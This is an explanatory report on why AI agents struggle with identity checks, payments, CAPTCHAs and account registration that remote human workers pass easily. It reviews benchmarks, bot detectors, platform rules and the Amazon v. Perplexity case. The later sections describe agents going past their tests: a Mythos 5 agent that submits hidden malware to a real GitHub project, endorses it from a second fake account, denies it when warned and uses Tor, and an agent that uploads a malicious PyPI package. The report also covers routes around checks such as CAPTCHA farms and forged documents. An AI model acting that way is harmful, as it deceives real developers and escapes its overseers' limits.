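# Identity, payment and verification barriers facing AI agents that remote humans do not face

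## What a remote worker has that an AI agent lacks

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software, websites and other tools. People already use agents to write programs, answer mail and run small websites. A remote worker, meaning a human who works only through a computer and a phone, visits the same websites and often produces the same files. But the two fare differently at checks, the steps where a service decides whether to accept an account, a payment or a contract. The people who designed most of today's checks had a human customer in mind.

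The human customer is a legal person, which means the law allows them to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Organisations can be legal persons too, but AI agents are not. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes technical systems to help institutions deal with agents, starts from that fact.

These barriers are relevant to the common claim that a human-level AI can, by definition, do whatever a human can do over the internet. The argument is that a remote worker acts only through a screen and a keyboard, so a system that matches a person at every mental task can do everything the remote worker does.

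Whether the claim holds depends partly on whether "can do" covers only ability (what a system can do once a service has admitted it) or also access (whether the service admits it). Humans can also have ability without access. For example, the freelance marketplace Upwork does not allow anyone under 18 to hold an account, according to a policy summary on the Upwork community forum, so even a sixteen-year-old who designs better than most professionals can't have one.

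### One freelance job, check by check

An adult graphic designer in the United States wants to find a client on Upwork, build the client a website and host it on a rented server. She registers with an email address and a phone number, and may have to enter a code that Upwork sends to her phone. Many websites also run bot detection, which scores a visitor's device, network address and behaviour to estimate whether the visitor is software. She seldom notices bot detection because she is using the laptop and home connection she has used for years.

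Upwork may also ask the designer to prove her identity when she joins, when she applies for jobs open only to people in the US, when something about her account looks wrong, or periodically. She has seven days to respond before the company may put her account on hold. She uploads a government-issued photo document and may also have to join a short video call or take a photo with her phone, to confirm that the document and her profile picture show the same person. Upwork's outside verification provider stores "selfie and liveness images", which suggests that it also tests whether the face shown to the camera belongs to a person present at that moment. Most people pass within minutes. Upwork accepts even United Nations refugee certificates, so a person without a passport can still prove their identity. If the designer doesn't complete the check, she cannot submit proposals, accept direct offers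 or withdraw earnings.

Winning a client takes a reputation, which no document supplies. Upwork displays a Job Success Score only after a freelancer has completed at least two projects for at least two clients within 24 months, and it warns that people whose score drops below 79% may struggle to win new work. Our designer has no score yet, so she must persuade a client without one. When a client makes an offer, she accepts it with a click. Under terms that Upwork revised in July 2026, that acceptance forms a binding contract, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry in a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Her click counts as a signature because she is a person the client can hold to the contract.

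A freelancer on Upwork must file tax details before she can withdraw her earnings. For a US freelancer, this means Form W-9, a signed tax declaration that includes her Social Security number or another taxpayer number. She then adds a bank account, which Upwork activates after a three-day security hold. On a fixed-price job, the money reaches her Upwork balance five days after the client approves the work.

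Renting the server involves much the same checks again. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, asks a new customer to provide an email address, contact details, a payment method and a billing address, accept a customer agreement, and enter a code sent to a phone. Sometimes it adds a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Hetzner, a German hosting company, may ask new customers for a copy of an identity document or a prepayment from a credit card in their own name, according to its *Fraud prevention FAQ* (2024). Hetzner also asks people not to register from a free email address or through a VPN, a service that hides the visitor's network address, because a VPN makes fraud harder to assess. At netcup, another host, customers can either prepay or have their face photographed and compared with an identity document.

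None of this is hard for her. It takes perhaps an hour of attention spread over a week or two, because she did the slow part years ago. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a paper on the institutions that markets of agents would need, points out that people easily take birth registration and the issuing of identity numbers for granted, though both are preconditions for using the legal system. She needed her birth record to get a passport, the passport or something like it to open a bank account, and the bank account to get a credit card. The name on her identity document must also match the name on her tax form and her withdrawal account, and Upwork tells freelancers to contact support over a mismatch as small as "Bob" for "Robert".

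### The same job for an agent with a principal

Suppose she now gives the job to an AI agent. She becomes its principal, the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts and who answers for it in law. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls the link between them "identity binding", which means authenticating a legal identity and then tying it to a particular agent or to its actions. The identity need not be visible to everyone the agent deals with. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), which proposes a way to make such links traceable, argues that holding principals liable is workable at present and holding agents themselves liable is not, because AI has no legal standing and the law of agency already attributes an agent's acts to a principal.

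In August 2026, Upwork began letting freelancers connect AI agents to their accounts through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI tools use outside services (Upwork, 2026). An agent can find suitable jobs, draft a proposal, relay messages from clients and submit finished work. Peter Sanborn, the company's chief business officer, said that agents had already been trying to log in on their users' behalf. Every connection runs through an authenticated Upwork account, so the freelancer's identity document, face and tax number cover the agent too.

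According to ConductAtlas, the terms of an earlier, invitation-only trial let the agent look things up unaided and prepare proposals and messages for the user to confirm. To make a contract or move money, the user had to log in and act on Upwork's own page. Anything the agent sent to other users had to be labeled as coming from the agent. A language model wrote ConductAtlas' account and no person had read it, so the details may be wrong, though Upwork's announcement is consistent with the general picture.

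A server is even easier for an agent to get. In April 2026 Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and protects them from attack, began letting agents open accounts, buy domain names and publish sites through a system it designed with the payments company Stripe. The user signs in to Stripe, which vouches for their identity to Cloudflare. Cloudflare then creates an account if the user has none and gives the agent a credential for it. Stripe also sends Cloudflare a token it can bill, so the agent never sees a card number, and caps spending at $100 a month per provider unless the user raises the limit. The user must still accept Cloudflare's terms of service. Bank accounts, long the hardest item on the list, are also starting to become easier to get. The Miami Herald reported that Meow, a San Francisco start-up, lets an agent form a company, obtain a tax number for it and open a business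 account from one typed instruction.

So an agent with a principal can borrow nearly everything it lacks, but the principal has to complete some steps herself, including any repeat of the face check. Multiple copies of an agent also have to share what they borrow. Upwork allows each customer one account, so a principal who runs fifty copies still has only one account, one score and one name to put on the form.

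A remote worker also takes on risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for agents, says that an agent can use only the files and credentials its operator gave it and still exceed the legal authority granted by its principal. As for who pays when that happens, *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for identifying agents, found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents.

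### The same job for an agent without one

An unsponsored agent has no principal who lends it an identity or takes responsibility for it. Clear examples are rare because somebody usually pays for the computer an agent runs on. The nearest public cases are agents whose operators give them a goal and then mostly don't intervene.

One of these agents had the goal of earning $100. A blog post in its name, *The Digital Identity Problem for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kristy AI, 2026), ranked the requirements for earning money online in six layers: email, phone, government identity document, bank account, platform account and reputation. The agent could sometimes get past the first layer. It registered at a code-hosting site, at TaskBounty, which takes sign-ups directly from software, and at a marketplace for small automation programs, which required a billing card before the agent could charge for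 anything. Upwork and its competitor Fiverr stopped it at identity verification. Another site, Superteam Earn, rejected its submissions because agents were not eligible, so an identity document would not have helped.

An agent can do without some of the things it lacks, and the best-known example is a bank account. FinTech Weekly's *AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* explains that software cannot satisfy a bank's know-your-customer check, the legally required identification of a customer, but a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a private key, a secret number that any program can generate. However, a wallet does not solve the payment problem for the Upwork job, because Upwork bars freelancers and clients who met on the site from paying each other elsewhere for two years, and its own payouts go to accounts in the verified name.

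The agent might buy or forge other items. It can rent a virtual phone number, though Kristy AI reported that services increasingly block these. It could fabricate an identity document, which Upwork treats as a crime and punishes with permanent suspension. A convincing forged passport is of little use without a tax number and a bank account in the same name. Setting up a company doesn't remove the problem either. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which favours building separate blockchain-based institutions for agents, concedes that shell companies and trusts leave an agent dependent on human directors or beneficiaries.

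| Item | Remote worker | Agent with a principal | Unsponsored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Has one | Borrows one or opens its own | Can open one; some sites refuse the provider |
| Phone number | Has one | Borrows it; the principal passes on the code | Can buy a virtual number; many services block these |
| Device and network history | Years of ordinary use | Does without, where the service offers agents an official connection | Starts with none |
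| Identity document | Passport or driving licence | Borrows the principal's | Must forge one or keep to sites that don't ask |
| Live face | Her own | The principal appears in person | Must fake one or find a human to appear |
| Tax number | Her own | Borrows the principal's or a company's | Has none; could only forge or misuse one |
| Bank account or card | In her own name | Spends through the principal's, often up to a limit | Does without, if the other side takes cryptocurrency |
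| Signature | Binds her | Binds the principal, within the authority given | Has no legal person behind it |
| Reputation | Builds with each client | Builds in the principal's name | Starts at zero, on sites that admit agents |

Reports from people who operate AI agents suggest that the work itself is only a small part of the obstacle. Field Notes Studio's *The Signup Wall* describes a small publishing business run by AI agents, which wrote and reviewed articles, built a website and tallied their own bills, but could not get past registration forms. A human could complete one of those forms in about two minutes and hand over the account, and the agents then carried on alone. EmaadS's *An AI agent tried to make money online for a day* reached the same view after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was set to look for honest income, saying the gate was "never the work, it's the trust".

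These are anecdotes, written by or for the agents concerned, about where particular agents with particular tools gave up. Luck and preparation also affected the results. Kristy AI registered at the code-hosting site Codeberg, while Field Notes Studio's agents failed there because Codeberg classes their email provider as disposable.

Field Notes Studio treats all its obstacles as tests of identity, which seems too simple. Several were image puzzles, which test performance, so an agent that sees and drags well enough will pass regardless of its identity. A request for a tax number tests whether the agent has one. A more skilled agent would get through the puzzles but still lack a birth record, though it might well be better at forging one or finding a person willing to lend theirs.

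## CAPTCHAs and bot detection

The image puzzles that stopped Field Notes Studio's agents are among the oldest checks on the web. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista put a test in front of its form for submitting web addresses, and spam fell by 95%, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University coined the name CAPTCHA in 2000, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

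An unsponsored agent might pass a CAPTCHA on ability alone, and fewer and fewer tasks are hard for software. When software became able to read distorted letters, designers distorted them further, until people struggled to read them too. Google bought the reCAPTCHA service in 2009 and moved it to grids of photos, and later to monitoring how visitors behave.

### From the puzzle to the account

If the graphic designer signs up on a site that uses one of the large CAPTCHA services, she may have to solve a puzzle, such as typing letters, picking photos out of a grid or dragging a piece into place.

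A CAPTCHA service calculates a risk score that the visitor never sees. Its script reads details of the visitor's device, such as the browser, installed fonts and graphics card. It also records the visitor's network address, whether that address has sent a suspicious amount of traffic, and activity on the page, including mouse movements and where the visitor clicks. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 relies on the score alone and shows no puzzle. Other services show a puzzle only when the score is inconclusive.

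If the service accepts her, it gives her browser a token, a string of characters valid for a short time. Her browser sends the token with the form. The site's server then checks the token with the CAPTCHA service and creates the account only if the token is genuine.

An agent can solve the puzzle and still not get in, because the service may withhold the token over a bad score or the token may expire before the agent submits the form. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had this kind of problem in 2026, during a cybersecurity test in which it had internet access by mistake. It tried to register at PyPI, the public index of Python software, to upload a malicious package. Hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript deal with the CAPTCHA, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026). The model read the letters in one image correctly,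 but the form returned an error, apparently because a separate hCaptcha check on the page had never completed.

In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) quotes an account of another puzzle, in which Mythos 5 had to find the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images so many times that the challenge expired. The CAPTCHA delayed Mythos 5, but it eventually uploaded its package.

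### How many puzzles agents solve

Researchers have often tested whether AI agents can solve CAPTCHAs, and the results vary a lot with the puzzles used and the software that connects the model to the browser.

*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Halligan, a general CAPTCHA solver built around GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Halligan treats every puzzle as a search, turning the instruction into a goal and the picture into a set of possible answers, then looking for the answer that fits best. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 challenges of 26 types, without having been trained on any of them. Nearly half of the failures came from ranking a worse answer above a better one, and 27% were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels off. Halligan typically needed about five seconds to work out an answer and six to carry it out, which is within the range of 3 to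 42 seconds that people take.

Newer models can do better without a special solver. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) compared several systems on the same 26 CAPTCHA types, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash got the highest average, ahead of Halligan.

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a much wider gap between agents and people. On its 225 puzzles of 20 types, people solved 93.3% and the best agent solved 40.0%. That agent was OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, operating a browser through the free framework Browser Use. MBZUAI's *CAPTCHAs aren't just annoying, they're a reality check for AI agents* points out that most tests of vision models show one picture and ask one question. These puzzles require the model to look, act, look again and correct itself, and a small error leaves it stuck.

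A year later, scores on Open CaptchaWorld were still uneven. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 55.6% for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro and 23.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026. Scores also vary by test. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of the puzzles in *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten puzzle types on plain pages.

Those tests mostly use copies of CAPTCHAs. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* used the real reCAPTCHA v2 on Google's demonstration page. Roundtable is a start-up that sells a rival way of detecting bots, so it benefits if CAPTCHAs look weak. It ran 75 trials with three models from 2025 and told each agent to try up to five challenges, but the agents often lost count and tried more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%.

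GPT-5 did worst of the three models because it reasoned for too long, clicking and unclicking the same squares until the challenge timed out. All three had trouble when reCAPTCHA replaced a photo they had just clicked, because they often mistook the change for an error and tried to undo it. They did worst on single pictures cut into sixteen tiles, where the visitor must click every tile that contains part of an object. No model solved more than 2% of these. The models nearly always selected a rectangle, whatever the object's shape.

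Agents on the open web meet some types of CAPTCHA more often than others. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this. They sorted the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites into 18 categories, simulated visitors who follow links at random to estimate how often each category comes up, and weighted models' scores by those estimates. An eight-billion-parameter model they trained on artificial puzzles beat the average weighted pass rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best existing model they tested, by 9.4%. Their model is far smaller than the leading commercial models, so an agent doesn't need the most capable model to get past common CAPTCHAs.

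The hardest recent test comes from *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026). The paper describes the older CAPTCHA benchmarks as largely solved. Its own 125 puzzles require an understanding of three-dimensional space. In one, the player has to get a sofa round the corner of a corridor, turning it back and trying again when it sticks.

Three of the researchers, none of whom had built the puzzles, solved 94.1% of them, taking 33 seconds on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. When a puzzle counted as solved only if the player solved three different versions of it, people scored 84.8% and GPT-6 Astra 58.4%. None of the three models' failures came from clicks that missed their intended target, and most came from misreading the picture, especially its depth.

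These research puzzles are harder for AI than the ones an agent usually meets at sign-up, so 74.1% probably understates how often GPT-6 Astra would solve an ordinary one. Websites could adopt puzzles like these, but the advantage might not last. After Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 worked examples, its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%.

Their results also bear on the time limits that caused GPT-5 to fail. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2% of the puzzles, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% at its lowest setting to 74.4% at its highest. This test had no time limit, so a live CAPTCHA might cut some of those attempts short. But GPT-6 Astra was also the best model at the medium setting, where it reasoned very little, using 319 tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. Kimi K3, a leading open model from China, used about 24,000 and solved 32.0%.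 Long deliberation therefore seems to be a weakness of particular models that developers can fix.

### Right answers, unusual clicks

The tests above score only the visitor's answer. A service that also scores behaviour can reject a visitor who answers correctly, and two groups have studied how much difference this makes.

In one part of their test, Song and colleagues counted a correct answer only if the record of clicks and drags matched the way a person would solve the puzzle. For a slider, that means a continuous drag to the right place. They also tried cluttered pages and harder versions of the puzzles. The table shows the average share of puzzles that three models from 2026 solved.

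| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder versions | Clicks and drags checked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

The columns don't all cover the same puzzles, because only some types had harder versions or rules about clicks. On the eight types with click rules, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.0% when only the answer counted, so applying the rules removed nearly three quarters of its successes. But Song and colleagues wrote the rules themselves and did not try to reproduce a commercial detector. A real service might be more lenient or check different things.

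In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people on CogCAPTCHA30, a set of 30 short tasks. The set combines image CAPTCHAs with classic psychology experiments, such as remembering a string of digits or judging whether two shapes are the same. They kept results from 97 people and 150 agent runs, 50 each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

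Agents and people scored about the same on the CAPTCHAs, but they clicked the tiles in different orders, changed direction at different rates and selected different numbers of wrong tiles. The experiment did not compare their mouse movements, because the agents only specified a target and other software made the click.

Agents matched people's scores on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a program to tell agents from people by how they worked. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen agent as more agent-like than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On those 13 tasks, the average AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.55 for a program given only the scores.

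That is a clear difference, but a site that blocked visitors based on one such task would also block a fair number of people. The three models may have matched people's CAPTCHA scores only because the laboratory version was easier to operate. In Roundtable's trials on Google's live page, the same models failed almost every puzzle in which an object spread over several tiles.

Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, the company behind Roundtable's product of the same name, which detects bots by their behaviour. They tried to defeat their own method by training open models on three decision-making games to copy the features the detector measured. The detector then classified the models as human in 66% of sessions on average, and in about 90% for the largest model, compared with at most 20% for the commercial models. When a trained model played a game it had not trained on, the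 figure fell to 20%. Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* concludes that the method works as long as the agent doesn't know what the detector measures. The same article reports that the leading commercial models behaved less like people than a much smaller open model did.

A behavioural check can keep out an AI agent that is as capable as a remote worker, because it tests whether a visitor clicks the way people do. A person passes without effort, but an AI could match her at every mental task and still click in an unusual order. An ordinary puzzle can't keep such an agent out for long.

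It is less clear how well commercial detectors do this. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five of them on 150 automated sessions each, split evenly between simple scripts, tools that take over a person's own browser, and AI agents. The detectors caught between 33% and 87% of the sessions, and Roundtable's own product caught the most. The two that rely mainly on device and network data did worst, because agents now often run in real browsers that look ordinary. Perfectly placed clicks and very regular timing exposed many of the agents. However, Roundtable did not measure how often each detector mistakes a person for a bot, so the ranking means little, because a detector could catch every bot by rejecting everybody.

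United Nations University calls limits on traffic from a single network address the most effective defence at present, because Google makes its CAPTCHAs harder or blocks the visitor when one address solves too many too quickly. A single agent working on its principal's laptop would seldom hit such a limit, but fifty copies sharing a home connection probably would.

### What hCaptcha claims

hCaptcha (2026), which runs one of the most widely used services, argued in February 2026 that its puzzles still work against bots and agents. It says that attack traffic regularly falls by 70% to 90% on sites that install its enterprise product, even where the site already had other defences. The company uses many types of puzzle at once, and when software starts to solve one too often, it changes or drops that type. It expects differences between human and machine vision to remain useful for years.

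hCaptcha profits if site owners believe this, and it gives the range without the data behind it. The claim may well be true all the same, since it concerns something that the benchmarks don't measure. Attack traffic can fall because software fails the puzzles, but also because each attempt costs more and attackers go elsewhere, and hCaptcha lists raising attackers' costs among the purposes of a CAPTCHA. That helps a site that receives millions of automated requests a day. It does much less against one agent that wants one account and can spend an hour getting it.

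Changing the puzzles may also delay automated solvers for less time than it used to. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which a solver that learns from use answered 85.4% of challenges correctly and recovered every time a simulated CAPTCHA operator altered the images.

### What CAPTCHAs cost people

Site owners can't simply make the puzzles harder, because people have to solve them too. United Nations University collected figures on the trouble people have with CAPTCHAs. In one study of text CAPTCHAs, people got about 9% wrong at the first attempt, and nearly 30% when capital letters mattered. Blind visitors can't use image grids. Up to half of users give up on the audio versions, which take 28 seconds on average, compared with about 10 for the visual ones. Tremors make small tiles hard to click, and time limits make that worse. In a 2011 case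 study, the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after the site replaced its CAPTCHA with hidden spam filters.

These figures are old, and some are for puzzles that few sites still use, but they show why a site might let some bots through rather than lose customers. They also complicate the comparison with remote workers, since a blind worker may find an image CAPTCHA harder than GPT-6 Astra does.

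Many people also solve CAPTCHAs for a living at CAPTCHA farms, businesses whose workers solve puzzles sent by customers' software. Teoh and colleagues ran Halligan in such farms for 30 days, and it solved 70.6% of the puzzles it received, none of which it had seen before. According to United Nations University, the farms are cheaper than commercial AI models, whose providers charge for each image. Open models that run on an ordinary laptop are now cheaper than the farms, because the only cost of each extra puzzle is electricity.

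An agent that can't solve a puzzle itself can therefore buy the answer, if it has some way to pay. It can also ask a person for help, as GPT-4 did with a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit in a test before its release in 2023. Neither method gives a new agent the designer's device and network history.

### Agents that decline to try

Some agents don't get past CAPTCHAs because they refuse to attempt them. In Roundtable's test of bot detectors, hCaptcha showed a puzzle to visitors it was unsure about. Many agents refused to try it, but most of those that tried solved it easily. Roundtable counted each refusal as a bot caught, so hCaptcha's result is an upper limit.

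Ding and colleagues planned for refusals by telling every model that the user had authorised it to solve the puzzles. If a model stopped to ask anyway, they replied that the puzzle was part of a test and did not guard any real website. Gemini 4 Argon still refused repeatedly in five attempts.

Refusals to solve CAPTCHAs reflect how a developer has trained or configured its product, which it can change, and aren't evidence that the model lacks the ability. Agents got past CAPTCHAs in tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, and Mythos 5 kept trying for hundreds of pages when it had a task to finish.

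An agent with a principal loses little by refusing to solve a CAPTCHA. The principal can solve it in half a minute and hand the browser back, and some sites now let agents identify themselves with signed requests instead. An agent without a principal has no one to solve the CAPTCHA for it if it refuses.

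## Registering accounts and being banned from platforms

After the CAPTCHA, most sites ask for an email address and send a link or a code to it. This proves little more than that the visitor can read mail there, because anyone can open a mailbox for free. Many sites therefore refuse addresses from providers that people use for throwaway accounts, which is why Field Notes Studio's agents failed to register at Codeberg.

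A code sent by text message works the same way, except that phone numbers cost money and are harder to get in bulk. Many countries require buyers to show an identity document to get a SIM card. A site can also recognise the virtual numbers that an unsponsored agent might rent by looking up which company issued them.

A site can also keep the device and network details its bot detection collects and use them later to work out whether two accounts belong to the same person.

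Some sites also check age. An agent or a child can pass if the site accepts whatever date of birth the visitor types, but governments have begun to demand stricter checks. Since December 2025, for example, Australia has required large social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. A platform can check age by asking for an identity document or by estimating it from a photo of the visitor's face. These rules are aimed at children, but a strict age check also stops an unsponsored agent. An adult principal can pass the check on her agent's behalf.

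### Who may open an account

GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing and reviewing code, doesn't allow bots to register accounts. "You must be a human to create an Account," according to its *Terms of Service*, which took effect in April 2026. GitHub does permit "machine accounts", which exist only to perform automated tasks, but a human must set up the account, accept the terms on its behalf, provide an email address and take responsibility for what it does. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

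This rule works well for an agent with a principal. Several people may direct the same machine account, and the rule doesn't limit how many copies of an agent use the account. An agent without a human sponsor can't comply, because the rule requires a human who accepts responsibility.

GitHub's terms don't allow an agent to complete the registration form by itself, but GitHub collects little identifying information. A free account requires a valid email address, and a real name is optional. An agent that breaks the rule still gets a working account, at least until somebody notices.

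Upwork goes further than GitHub in admitting agents, since it now offers them an official connection to a freelancer's account. Amazon's conditions, by contrast, barred "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon has also written rules against particular automated visitors, including ChatGPT-User, which ChatGPT uses to fetch live information (Modern Retail, 2025). These rules work only if the agent identifies itself, and Amazon's best-known dispute is with a company whose agent did not identify itself.

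### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an AI agent called the Assistant. A customer can sign in to Amazon in Comet and ask the Assistant to find or buy a product. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. The Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

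An agent like this uses the same links, buttons and forms as the customer. As Educated Guesswork points out, that means the customer can use AI on a site whether or not the site's owner wants it.

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be authorised to use the store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a user-agent string (a label that browsers send to websites) that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. On 31 October 2025, Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter accusing Perplexity of taking steps to hide what its agent was doing (Amazon, 2025), and it sued a few days later.

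Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage.

Amazon had a useful precedent in Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 case described in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). People had voluntarily given Power Ventures their Facebook logins. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that the company was breaking the CFAA if it carried on after a cease-and-desist letter.

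Perplexity replied that it had never accessed Amazon's computers. It argued, "The only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). It made a broader case in public, accusing Amazon of not believing in a customer's "right to hire labor", as CX Dive reported. On this view, the Assistant is no different from a person the customer asks to do the shopping.

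In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The customer's consent was not enough. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

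On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the judges first considered which computers communicate with each other. Only the browser on the customer's machine connects directly to Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions.

The judges then considered whether Perplexity was using the Assistant as a tool to access Amazon. They concluded that the customer accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not itself be accessing Amazon, because the CFAA is about access by a person. The court wrote that however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

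The judges also worried that if Perplexity had violated the CFAA, customers who asked the Assistant to shop for them might have committed a crime by helping. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and courts interpret unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused.

The ruling helps an agent whose principal has an account, because the court treated the agent's visit as the principal's own. But it concerned a temporary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws. The ruling also depended on how Comet works. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit, so an agent that browses from its developer's servers may not get the same protection.

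An unsponsored agent has no customer a court could attribute the visit to. Since the court ruled out attributing the visit to the agent itself, a judge following the same reasoning would probably look for whoever was running it.

The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to give agents access. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves customers. If they are the ones accessing the site, Amazon could in principle bring claims against them.

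The Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers behaved. That accusation could matter a lot, because the August ruling depends on what those servers do. For now, no order bars Comet from Amazon's store.

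### Agents that opened their own accounts

Comet's users already have Amazon accounts, so an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, is better evidence on whether an agent can open its own account. The agents had an operator, but nobody at AISI had lent them an identity or knew they were registering anywhere.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on simulated computer networks in late July 2026. Each agent had to break into the networks and retrieve a piece of protected data. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people.

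Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent found a real software project on GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It opened a GitHub account and proposed a change to the project that looked like a bug fix but contained hidden malware. It then opened a second account, posed as another person and endorsed the change. It also emailed the project's maintainers under invented names.

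Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. After another GitHub user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and planned to post a supporting comment from the second account a few minutes later, so that the two comments would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, gave the warning, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

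GPT-5.6 Sol registered more widely, opening accounts with six companies that route internet traffic to people's computers and passing four CAPTCHAs along the way, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), which drew on AISI's technical report. OpenAI (2026) confirms that the model registered with outside companies of this kind but doesn't mention the CAPTCHAs.

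GitHub's ban on bots opening accounts did not keep Mythos 5 out. The site's technical restrictions may have slowed the agent, since it used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around some of them. AISI found out when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going outside the exercise. AISI isn't sure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, although in one passage that iTnews quotes,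 Mythos 5 reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real".

These conditions make it hard to say how often agents would do this elsewhere. They matter less for judging whether agents can do it, because GitHub and the six other companies weren't part of the test and had no reason to make registration easier than usual.

But it is unclear whether the result would hold on stricter sites. iTnews doesn't say how many registrations failed, so we can't compare the agent's success rate with a person's. It also doesn't report that any of the six companies asked for a phone code, a payment card or an identity document. Upwork's identity check stopped the agent that Kristy AI described, and nothing in AISI's test suggests that Mythos 5 would have passed it.

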